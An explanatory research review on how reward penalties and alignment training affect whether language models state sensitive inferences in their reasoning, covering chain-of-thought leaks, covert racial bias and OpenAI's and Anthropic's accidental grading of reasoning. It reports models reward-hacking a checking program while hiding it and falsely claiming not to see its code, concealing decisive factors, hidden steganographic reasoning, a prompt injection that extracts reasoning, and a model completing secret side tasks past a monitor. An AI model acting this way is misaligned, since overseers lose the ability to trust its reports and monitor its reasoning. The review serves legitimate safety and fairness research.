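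These answers could be a single word or number, so a filter that looks for names and identity numbers would miss them. Refusals could also reveal a diagnosis. Qwen3 32B refused to answer the mental-health question for 75% of people with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of people without one. It answered "no" for most of the others without a diagnosis. If half the people in the records have such a diagnosis, a refusal raises the probability that the person has one from 50% to 75%.

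The model checked the diagnosis in its reasoning before refusing, so this isn't a case of concealment. It also didn't have to infer the diagnosis, because the record stated it. But the twin records are a form of counterfactual test, and the same comparison would work for the meal plan even if the model's reasoning avoids mentioning religion.

### What fewer words achieve

Keeping private details out of the reasoning has benefits even if the model still uses them. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) consider attackers who can read a model's output directly or who later get access to stored logs. They put personal information in prompts and told six models not to repeat it. The information leaked in 52.3% of runs when they asked for it directly, and in 86.3% when they also asked the models to reason step by step.

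Hiding the reasoning from users doesn't fully prevent leaks. Green and colleagues used a *prompt injection*, an instruction an attacker inserts into the model's input, to make models repeat their reasoning. In an average of 24.7% of cases, this exposed at least one private detail that a similar attack on the system prompt did not. Models also accidentally included reasoning in their answers about 5.6% of the time. Puerto and colleagues found that their training reduced leaks under the same kind of attack.

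Some systems keep a model's reasoning in the conversation history, so private details in that reasoning can also reappear later. Otroshi Shahreza tested this by removing another person's record after the first reply, leaving the earlier reasoning in place, and asking the model what it had found. There were 57 conversations in which Olmo 3 7B Think had included protected details in its reasoning but not its reply, and it repeated part of the record in 8 of them. Keeping the record out of the first round of reasoning would have prevented this.

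The benefit of keeping an inference out of the reasoning depends on who reads the log. An employee searching for "Muslim" or "diabetes" would no longer find the user who asked for the meal plan, and nobody could mistake a wrong guess for a recorded fact. But the log would usually still contain the request, with its meal hours and insulin doses, and anyone who gave that request to another language model could get the same inference.

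## What reward pressure does to stated reasoning

A developer who trains a model on rewritten examples decides what its reasoning will look like, but one who uses a reward only scores what the model tries. The model may then learn either to ignore a user's religion or to use it without saying so. Several experiments show which of the two models tend to learn, but they involve cheating, nationality and gender stereotypes, not a user's health or religion. OpenAI and Anthropic have also each accidentally graded some of their models' reasoning.

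### Penalizing the reasoning directly

In March 2025, OpenAI published an experiment on penalizing models for their stated reasoning. The models had learned *reward hacking* on coding tasks, which is getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend. According to *Do models say what they learn?*, a write-up of preliminary experiments on loan decisions, the models typically described these hacks openly in their reasoning. OpenAI then penalized reasoning that a monitor flagged. It concluded that such training "does not eliminate all misbehavior and can cause a model to hide its intent", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

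That wording suggests the penalty removed some of the hacking and hid some of the rest. OpenAI recommended against putting strong pressure on the reasoning of its most capable models.

*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* reports that content a developer penalizes can persist in disguised form. But Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, found that models have much more trouble learning to hide a whole train of reasoning than a message.

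A model can hide a guess based on two cues by simply leaving it out of its stated reasoning. The model in OpenAI's experiment may also have simply left reasoning out, since, as Schulz and colleagues point out, nobody showed that it needed the reasoning it stopped writing.

### Penalizing only the answer

A penalty on the answer can also change the reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, an early research note, describes experiments with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one puzzle, the model read which objects set off a detector and had to predict whether a new object would. The model lost some reward each time it used the word "detector" in its final explanation, up to a limit. The penalty did not apply to the chain of thought, but the word became rarer there too, and in some runs it disappeared.

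In another experiment, the model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid of zeros and ones. It had access to a command line and a program that checked its answer. The researchers had replaced the correct answer in the program with a wrong one, so correct solutions always failed. The model could pass only by reading the stored answer or editing the program.

The researchers penalized the model for using the phrase "ground truth", the program's name for the stored answer, in its explanations. The phrase almost disappeared from the model's reasoning too, where an ordinary synonym usually replaced it. The model kept reading the stored answer, and its task performance didn't change.

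A model could achieve this by making one phrase less likely everywhere. To rule that out, the researchers replaced the phrase penalty with a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which penalized any explanation that mentioned reading the program. The judge didn't see the reasoning or the commands. Its later ratings of the reasoning showed that such mentions fell there too, from about 0.32 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model passed 82.6% of the time, compared with 93.8% without the penalty. In one run four times as long, the rating fell to 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%.

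Only cheating could succeed, so the pass rate also measures how often the model cheated. The penalty eliminated about an eighth of the cheating and made much of the rest harder to see. In most attempts, the model claimed it couldn't see the program's code, though it read the code in the same turn.

The research note proposes two reasons for this spillover from answers to reasoning. The same weights produce both, so a model that learns to write careful answers may write careful reasoning too. The answer also follows from the reasoning, so reasoning that avoids a topic makes an answer that avoids it more likely, and training reinforces both. In simplified form, one training update is

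$$\Delta\theta=(r_{\text{task}}+r_{\text{pen}})(g_{\text{reasoning}}+g_{\text{answer}})$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $r_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for passing, $r_{\text{pen}}$ is the (negative) reward from the penalty, and each $g$ is the change in weights that would make that part of the response more likely. Although $r_{\text{pen}}$ depends only on the answer, it also multiplies $g_{\text{reasoning}}$. One of the researchers suggests deleting that product, so that the penalty no longer acts directly on the reasoning.

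With a reasoning penalty, the spillover onto the answer is the product of $r_{\text{pen}}$ and $g_{\text{answer}}$. Applying the penalty only to the reasoning would remove this product, and with it some of the pressure to drop the inference. This would make concealment more likely, even though it might seem more precise.

The researchers also tried using one copy of the model for the reasoning and another for the answer. This sometimes preserved the word "detector" in the reasoning, but results varied a lot between runs.

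These experiments used one small model, and the cheating was easy and always necessary. Other researchers commenting on the note expected less spillover in larger models, which may separate reasoning from answers more sharply. Spillover still matters for sensitive inferences because companies' public rules mostly concern what users see. A developer could penalize answers that make assumptions about a user's health, never grade the reasoning, and end up with a model that no longer states those assumptions in either.

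### Learning to decide by nationality

A model can also learn to use an attribute without stating it when there is no penalty for stating it. In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, to approve or reject $5,000 loans from descriptions that gave each applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The "correct" decision was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model earned up to 2 points for a correct decision and up to 1 for following the format, and the content of its reasoning didn't affect the reward.

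The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applications, its decisions matched the nationality rule about 99.5% of the time, but it never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, up slightly from 42.8% before training, and mostly in an opening summary of the applicant.

The model's reasoning still changed with the applicant's nationality. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, a 65-year-old man spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model described the shortfall as a minor concern when he was Canadian, but wrote that the risk of default was relatively high when he was American.

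To test whether the decision followed from this reasoning, the researchers took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality. They kept the reasoning, switched the nationality in the application and had the model decide again. About 85% of decisions stayed the same. Nationality therefore affected most decisions through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it. Comparing many pairs would reveal the double standard, but searching each response for "Canadian" would not.

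The researchers' suggested explanation is that this model's reasoning did not use nationality as an argument before training, so training had no such argument to reinforce. They found some support for this in other attributes. An attribute tended to be cited more often after training if its use in the model's reasoning had gone with correct decisions beforehand, and less often if it had gone with wrong ones. Most of these changes were small, and the researchers caution that their method for detecting such citations was unreliable.

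If a model often writes "probably Ramadan" before its best meal plans, training might therefore make it write this more often, unless a penalty stops it. A model that never writes it can still learn to leave out pork. The loan applications stated the nationality, however, so the model didn't have to infer it and only had to learn how to use it. The chat model's earlier safety training may also have discouraged it from giving nationality as a reason.

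Yan and Hewitt found a similar pattern in newer and larger models. In one task, models compared two answers that people had liked equally, one labelled as Gemini's and one as Claude's, and the reward favoured Gemini's. After training, three models with 20 to 120 billion parameters gave scores closer to the biased target than to a tie at least 93% of the time, but their reasoning rarely discussed which company's model had written the answer. Across this task and two others, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the responses that exploited the reward. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

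As a remedy, the researchers had a language model guess what the reward favours from responses and their rewards. They added this description to half the prompts in a new training run, then trained the model to write the same responses without seeing it. The monitor then flagged 85% of the exploiting responses. The models still exploited the reward 79% of the time, down from 87%, so the remedy mostly made the behaviour visible. Applied to inferences about a user's religion, it would teach the model to state the inference in its reasoning, which a reasoning penalty discourages.

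Rewarding only a model's answers does not always make its stated reasoning less faithful. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained this way cite planted cues more often than models whose training also scored the reasoning. Their faithfulness improves at first and then levels off. The survey warns that citing cues is a narrow measure of faithfulness.

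### Scoring explanations without seeing their causes

Developers often score responses with a *reward model*, a model that predicts which responses people would prefer. Its input includes the explanation and the answer, but it can't detect whether anything the explanation omits affected the answer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested how this limitation affects explanations.

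In their gender-stereotype task, Llama 3.1 8B chose a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence, such as one about a client who hears good things about a toolmaker's service. The researchers instructed the model in the prompt not to rely on stereotypes about professions. They then replaced "toolmaker" with "person" and asked again. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the original answer was stereotypical, the new answer was not, and the model didn't acknowledge the stereotype in its explanation.

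They first used a reward model to choose the best of 16 responses from Llama, without training Llama itself. The share of stereotypical answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, while acknowledgments rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

For training, they sampled ten responses to each prompt and taught Llama to prefer the one with the highest score over the one with the lowest. They repeated this with two reward models:

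| Training | Unfaithful explanations, 8B reward model | Unfaithful explanations, 27B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary reward model | 13.2% | 20.8% |
| Reward model told when the profession changed the answer | 8.0% | 10.7% |

Training with the 27B reward model raised the rate of unfaithful explanations by about half, while training with the 8B one made no clear difference. So the harm depends on what the reward model scores highly.

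The bottom row shows the remedy. During training, the researchers compared Llama's answers to the original and neutral sentences. When the answers differed, then before the reward model scored the response, they added a sentence to it saying that it had relied on a gender stereotype. They did this whether or not Llama's explanation had acknowledged the stereotype, so Llama couldn't avoid the lower score by leaving the stereotype out of its explanation.

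The remedy worked less well on a mathematics task where the prompt contained the solution and told Llama not to use it. Unfaithful explanations rose from 24.8% to 27.2% after ordinary training with the 27B reward model, and to 28.3% with the remedy. A stricter version, which added the admission only when access to the solution had turned a wrong answer into a right one, lowered the rate to 23.6%.

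For sensitive inferences, the remedy suggests penalizing use instead of words. In the notation of the reasoning penalty,

$$R(x,a)=Q(a)-\lambda\,U(x,x')$$

where $x$ is the user's request, $x'$ is the same request without the cue, and $U$ is 1 if the answer depends on the cue and 0 if it does not. With the invented scores from the earlier reward table, silent use would now earn 0.48 and dropping the inference 0.70.

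This task is also closer to a sensitive inference than the loan task, because Llama guesses someone's gender from their profession, although that person isn't the user. Estimating $U$ for meal plans would take many runs of each request. Someone would also have to write a version of each request without the cue, which Ferreira and colleagues expect to be difficult when attributes are subtle. The penalty would discourage harmful silent adjustments, but also the kind a considerate cook makes.

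Rewards can also protect privacy by encouraging models to reason about it. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) used about 700 synthetic examples to teach models to reason about which disclosures suit a situation. The training reduced leaks by up to 40% on a separate benchmark. That benchmark measures what models disclose, so a model could do well on it and still make and use inferences about the user.

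### OpenAI's accidental grading

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the models it uses to grade responses during reinforcement learning had also seen the chain of thought. It discovered this after building a system to scan past training runs. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, whose *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

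OpenAI checked for damage by comparing scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that could not, and found no clear difference. It also tracked a *monitorability score*, which measures how well a monitor can detect certain behaviour from a model's reasoning. The version that Yan and Hewitt use multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor flags by the share of good cases it leaves alone, so a monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81. OpenAI's score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

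In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded reasoning, for example to see whether doing so would make it sound more confident. The amounts of training it tried did not substantially change the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is mainly about rare content. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the reward only in those, the penalty would apply to 15 in every million training attempts (the reviewer wrote 150, apparently a multiplication error). The model could then learn to stop mentioning the goal without any visible change in the average score. Redwood Research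 thought it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the grading had suppressed mentions of such goals or of similarly worrying things.

The comparison of graders also can't rule out a small effect from seeing the reasoning. Graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time anyway, which would hide a 1% effect.

Mentions of a user's religion are probably rare too, so the same objection applies. If a grader that rewards tact marked down the occasional line identifying someone as a diabetic Muslim, the model might stop writing such lines while its monitorability score stayed the same. OpenAI's results are therefore some evidence that light, accidental grading leaves most reasoning intact, but very little evidence about sensitive inferences. OpenAI could learn more by counting how often its models mention users' religion before and after the affected training, and by comparing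 their answers.

### Anthropic's accidental grading

A technical error at Anthropic exposed a larger share of its models' reasoning. The error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, according to the company's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The episodes covered computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases, the reasoning also reached *preference models*, Anthropic's term for reward models. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

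A grader with access to the reasoning doesn't necessarily base the reward on it. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet cell contains the right number would ignore the reasoning, while a preference model might give a lower score for an awkward remark in it. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

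In one test of that ability, a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change. The difference doesn't show that the exposure was responsible, because Mythos Preview differs from the earlier models in many other ways.

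Anthropic also replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. If the model had been storing information in its exact choice of words, the paraphrase should have hurt its performance. Anthropic concludes that when a topic is missing from the reasoning, the model probably isn't working through it in many sequential steps. The model could still make inferences that need no written steps, such as guessing a user's religion from their meal times.

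According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic has evidence from interpretability tools that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. This unwritten judgment was about the situation rather than a user's traits, and nobody has linked it to the accidental grading.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier error of this kind at Anthropic, which affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. It suggests checking future runs by changing only the reasoning in a sample of attempts and seeing whether the reward changes.

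Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but that these accidents are not the main cause. He thinks spillover probably matters more, because Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and answers and sometimes reason in their answers. He also thinks the examples models imitate before reinforcement learning may teach them to leave some reasoning unwritten.

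Anthropic's account partly supports the second possibility. Early in training, Mythos Preview imitated transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some models at the start of that chain had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If a developer penalizes one model for mentioning religion and then trains the next on its transcripts, the next model could learn not to mention religion without being penalized itself.

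### Reconciling the experiments and the accidents

The experiments found large effects on stated reasoning, while OpenAI found no clear effect from its accident and Anthropic doesn't know. The results are easier to reconcile with the training conditions side by side:

| Training | What the reward could depend on | Was the unstated behaviour useful? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 penalty | Reasoning and task success | Yes | Some hacking remained, unstated |
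| Phrase penalty with the checking program | Explanation and task success | The model needed it to pass | Phrase almost vanished, and cheating continued |
| Loans by nationality | Decision and format | It determined the decision | Model followed nationality but never cited it |
| Pronouns, 27B reward model | Explanation and answer | Often | Unfaithful explanations rose by about half |
| OpenAI's accident | Reasoning visible to a grader in 1.5% of attempts | Unknown, probably varied | No clear change |
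| Anthropic's accident | Reasoning visible in about 8% of episodes | Unknown, probably varied | Unknown |

The strength of the penalty explains much of the difference. In the experiments with the checking program, the researchers lowered the reward when a chosen kind of content appeared. OpenAI's affected grader was meant to score something else, and including the reasoning in its input barely changed its scores, if at all. A deliberate penalty on sensitive inferences would be more like the experiments, because the detector would target the same content throughout training.

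Duration complicates this comparison. Companies train their models for so long that even a weak influence can add up. As a rough guess, Redwood Research supposes that a whole training run might involve ten trillion tokens. If graders saw the reasoning in 1.5% of the attempts, and this changed 1% of their scores, the affected text would come to

$$10^{13}\times 0.015\times 0.01=1.5\times10^{9}$$

or 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood Research thinks this could exceed the amount of training in almost any published experiment on the subject. The estimate assumes that weak pressure adds up in proportion, for which there is little evidence. But it means that a developer can't assume that a small reasoning penalty is harmless because a short trial with it changed nothing.

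How useful the information is to the task affects whether a model stops using it or only stops mentioning it. In the checking-program experiment, the model would have failed without the forbidden information, so it kept using it and stopped mentioning it. The loan model needed to use nationality to get full marks. A model that tailors meal plans is in a similar position if the grader rewards tailoring. These experiments don't show whether a model would stop tailoring if doing so earned no reward.

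Anthropic took this into account when it trained Mythos Preview not to exceed its permissions or take destructive shortcuts. The new training tasks rewarded the model only for avoiding these behaviours, not for completing the task, because rewarding completion could have encouraged covert versions of them. A developer could similarly penalize a model for using a user's religion in tasks where tailoring the answer isn't rewarded. The model might still tailor its answers in tasks where tailoring is rewarded.

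As models improve, they may become able to make more inferences without writing them in their reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI report that base models that predict text more accurately are also better at reasoning without a chain of thought. They expect more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from its own testing that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

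None of these training experiments used probes to check whether a penalty had changed what the model represents. This hardly matters for the checking program, because the commands show that the model read the stored answer. An inference about a user's religion leaves no such record, so the same result could be concealment or a proxy effect.

Further training might help distinguish removed inferences from hidden ones. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) trained three models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one that had been trained against a monitor. They used a reward based on mutual information, much like the one Anwar and colleagues proposed, and monitors could then learn more from the reasoning of all three models. A developer could try this on a copy of a model that no longer mentions religion. If "probably Ramadan" reappeared after a few training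 steps, the model had probably kept the inference. If it reappeared only after long training, the model might have learned to make the inference again.

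## Ordinary alignment training and race, before and after

For race, unlike in the reward experiments, researchers have compared what a model represents before and after training. A developer first trains a *base model* to predict text. *Alignment training* then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which discourages racist statements. The comparison is possible because Meta and some other developers publish both versions. Alignment training is probably the largest-scale example of training models not to say certain things about a sensitive attribute, though it isn't a reasoning penalty.

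### A question and a word list

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B. They wrote 9,232 prompts about stereotypes that link Black people with unpleasantness, guilt and weapons. In the *explicit* prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that, for example, black is more related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In the *implicit* prompts, they listed the two objects and told the model to write "black" or "white" after each, using each word once. The two kinds of prompt had similar wording and length, and each came in four variations.

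An unbiased model would agree with almost none of the explicit statements. On the implicit prompts, it would pair "black" with the negative word half the time.

| | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit bias | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

After alignment training, the model rejected most of the stereotypes when asked about them, but it followed them more often when pairing words.

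Part of the rise in implicit bias may come from better instruction-following. Base models often fail to do the task in a prompt, and random pairings pull the score towards 50%. If the base model had paired words at random two thirds of the time and otherwise behaved like the aligned model, it would have scored about 64%. The base model's explicit score is also close to chance. So there is good evidence that the association survived training, but weaker evidence that training strengthened it.

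### Race or colour

The aligned model seemed to treat "black" and "white" as colours rather than races. When Sun and colleagues told it to consider the words purely as colours, its implicit bias was 93.6%, almost the same as before. When they replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the bias fell to 38.5%. A score below 50% means the model gave the negative word to the White-sounding name more often.

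To find out what the models represented, the researchers used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They did this on the smaller 8B versions of Llama 3. They first saved the activations for "black" and "white" while a model processed an implicit prompt. They then asked the model whether a placeholder word referred to race or color, and replaced the placeholder's activations with the saved ones. The *race-blind score* compares how much this changed the probability of each answer, averaged over the layers that the activations came from:

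$$r_{\text{blind}}=\Delta P_{\text{color}}-\Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

A positive score means that the activations pushed the model towards "color", and a negative score means that they pushed it towards "race".

| Words in the implicit prompt | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| The same words, described as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Racially marked names | −0.345 | −0.038 |

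In the aligned model, the ambiguous words scored almost the same as words explicitly described as colours. The names had the opposite effect, so the model could represent race when the context made it clear.

The base model's scores are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues take scores near zero to mean that the model represented race and colour about equally. But its score for names was also near zero, although a name like DeShawn does not refer to a colour. The model may have been bad at answering the multiple-choice question. The difference between names and colours within the aligned model is therefore more convincing than the difference between the two models.

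The researchers also had the 70B models describe their own activations. On implicit prompts, the aligned model's descriptions mentioned race 74% less often than the base model's. On explicit prompts, where race is more clearly the subject, they still mentioned it 60% less often. A model that has learned to avoid talking about race might leave it out of these descriptions even when its activations represent it. A separately trained probe would avoid this problem because it doesn't rely on the model's own words.

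### Why this looks like a proxy effect

Sun and colleagues then tested whether making the aligned 8B model represent race would change its pairings. They took the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the model processed implicit prompts. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2% overall, and from 90% to 57.5% for weapons.

Any disruption to a model might push its pairings towards 50%, so a fall in bias doesn't by itself show that race was responsible. But inserting the activations in early layers reduced bias the most, and inserting them after layer 18 did little or nothing, a pattern that general disruption would not obviously produce. Each measurement covered only 40 prompts.

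The aligned model's bias fell when its representation of race was stronger. If the model had been concealing its use of race, the bias should have stayed the same or increased. The bias was also lower with names, which made the model represent race. It was strongest when the model represented the words as colours, so this looks like a proxy effect, in which the word "black" affected the answer through its other associations without the model representing race as such.

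The researchers suggest that representing race activates safeguards the model learned in alignment training, and that these safeguards are not activated when the model represents only colours.

Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the model represents. Pairing a colour with "guilty" is a proxy effect for race only under that standard, and a sceptic could object that it isn't racial bias.

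They also trained the 8B model on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms, roughly the opposite of teaching it not to mention race. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 42.4%. But the example answers also described discrimination, such as unequal enforcement of workplace rules, so the model may have learned more than how to recognize race.

The main weakness is that the evidence comes from two different models. The aligned 70B model showed explicit bias on only 8.1% of prompts, but the aligned 8B model showed it on 61.1%. The researchers tested the proposed mechanism on the 8B model, whose safeguards often failed even when the prompt was explicit.

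### Dialect as a cue

Nobody's race follows from the word "black" in a list, but a person's dialect can be a cue to race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models tweets in African American English and Standard American English. In one set, each pair had the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They then measured how likely each model was to describe the writer with a given adjective. For matched pairs, the score for an adjective $t$ is

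$$q(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(t\mid \text{African American English}_i)}{P(t\mid \text{Standard American English}_i)}$$

A positive score for "lazy" means the model associates laziness more with the first dialect. The researchers call these associations *covert* because the prompt never mentions race. They measured *overt* stereotypes by naming the racial group.

The researchers compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which did, to see what that training changes. The table shows how favourable each model's strongest associations were, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

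| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When the prompt named African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| When only the dialect differed | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Overt stereotypes became much more positive, but covert ones did not change significantly. The test used only nine prompts per model, so it could have missed a moderate change, and the two models may differ in other ways.

The covert associations also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. For murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

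Hofmann and colleagues think covert bias survives because developers know about overt racism and train against it, while common feedback datasets have no examples that teach models to treat the two dialects equally. The same could happen with religion if a developer penalizes the word "Muslim" but never compares the meal plans.

These results could reflect concealment or a proxy effect, because the researchers didn't examine whether the models represented the writers as Black. The covert associations most closely matched the stereotypes Americans reported about African Americans in 1933, which suggests a link to race. But the models could also have learned from web pages that mock the dialect to associate it directly with laziness.

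Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *Aligning to What?* by training the models themselves. They applied three preference-training methods to Llama 3 8B and one to Mistral 7B, then repeated the dialect test. The overall pattern of covert associations barely changed, while the overt associations changed more.

However, Llama's covert pattern differed from the one in the 2024 study. Llama associated both very good and very bad traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English. Meta's aligned version, which had far more training, had a flatter pattern but associated most traits with Standard American English. So more training can change covert associations, but it doesn't necessarily improve them.

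### Newer models

The contrast between names and less direct cues also appears in recent commercial models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models judged a person hireable 3.1 percentage points more often when an otherwise identical text had a Black name rather than a White one, but 30.5 points less often when the same content was written in African American English rather than Standard American English. All 19 models showed both effects.

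Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the kind of hiring bias that is easiest to audit. But names did not remove every stereotype, since the models also judged people with Black names self-disciplined 6 points less often. This weakens the idea that recognizing race is enough to activate safeguards. Bai and colleagues had earlier found that replacing "black" with African names reduced negative associations but did not eliminate them. Neither study compared aligned models with their base versions, so they can't show what alignment training changed.

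*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open models refused more requests when users said they were Black, but almost none when the requests were in African American English.

Avoiding judgments about race can disadvantage people. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI and Anthropic models play a game in which a simulated participant draws a coloured chip and reports its colour. The model must estimate how often the participant tells the truth. An estimate of one half makes the report uninformative, so the researchers treat it as the model declining to assess the participant.

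In the configuration with the widest gap, the model declined to assess participants described as Black 46% of the time, compared with 9% for those described as white. If $\pi$ is the share of cases where the model declines and $d$ is its average estimate in the others, then declining lowers the average estimate by

$$\Delta=\pi\left(d-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With an invented $d$ of 0.75, the loss is about 0.12 for Black participants and 0.02 for white ones. An audit of only the completed assessments would miss this difference, because Black participants received slightly more trust in those.

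The models often explained that they were declining because they weren't using the person's race, but this explanation depended on the wording. It appeared with "Black" but not with the Spanish "negro", and never with "Indigenous". A reasoning penalty that relies on a list of religious terms could teach a similarly narrow rule that wouldn't cover indirect clues such as a request for meals before dawn.

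Writing out reasoning may help some models avoid stereotypes. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) used a word-pairing test covering 15 stereotypes, where 0 means no bias and 1 means complete agreement with the stereotype. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 0.59 to 0.18, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B barely changed. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason by default.

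Reasoning had the least effect on stereotypes about "dark" and "light" skin, perhaps because those words have common meanings unrelated to people. If the other improvements depend on the model identifying in its reasoning that a word list is about race, a penalty on mentioning race could undo them. But reasoning isn't a dependable safeguard. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) found that telling models to think step by step had mixed effects on gender bias.

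### A challenge to the mechanism

*Aligned but Blind* implies that alignment training changes how a model represents race. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found little such change in three pairs of base and aligned models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "lazy" or "diligent" in a description of Italians, and measured which sentence each model gave a higher probability.

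The researchers first added noise to the word that identified the group, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original activations one position at a time to see where the preference came back. The base model's activations restored the aligned model's preference about as well as the aligned model's own activations did, and vice versa. After alignment training, the preference for racial stereotypes was slightly weaker in all three model pairs.

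The two studies can both be right. The sentences Yahia and colleagues used generally make the group clear, while in the word lists "black" could mean a race or a colour. Training might change how a model resolves that ambiguity without changing how it represents race when the context is clear. Model size could also help explain the different results.

Comparing the probabilities of two sentences doesn't require a model to follow instructions, so a base model isn't at a disadvantage. Bias did not rise on this measure, at least for race, which makes it more plausible that some of the rise in the word-list experiment came from better instruction-following. Repeating the probability test with ambiguous words on the 70B models would help settle this.

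*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also found that the locations of bias-related neurons barely changed across eight stages of Olmo 3 7B's later training. But it included no checkpoints from before that training, so it can't rule out a change at the start.

### From race to a user's religion

The word-list experiment is a poor match for an inference about a user. The aligned model had to choose between two meanings of a word, neither of which concerned the person who typed it. A model that infers from a meal schedule that someone is Muslim has to combine cues about that person. Dialect is a closer match, but in most of the dialect tests, models had to judge the writer of a text rather than help a user.

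Alignment training changes how models follow instructions, when they refuse and what tone they use, as well as how they talk about race. To isolate the effect of discouraging talk about race, a researcher could train two copies of a base model on the same preference data, but leave out the examples about race for one copy. Comparing the copies on names, dialect and ambiguous words would show which changes depend on those examples.

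If a reasoning penalty had the effect that Sun and colleagues describe, the fasting user's menu might still leave out pork even though the model no longer represented the user as Muslim. The model then wouldn't recognize the case as sensitive, so it would have no reason to apply OpenAI's rule about asking the user or disclosing an assumption in such cases.

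## Models trained to know something and not say it

When a probe finds no sign of a user's religion in an ordinary chatbot, researchers can't tell whether the model made no inference or the probe missed it. Some have therefore built models that hide a known piece of information, so that they can check whether an auditor finds it. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments. Here, saying that a model "knows" something means only that the information changes its answers.

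Researchers can use these models to demonstrate that concealment is possible and to measure how well different tools detect it. Because the models' makers deliberately trained them to conceal, the results can't establish that a reasoning penalty would cause concealment.

### A model that knows the user's gender

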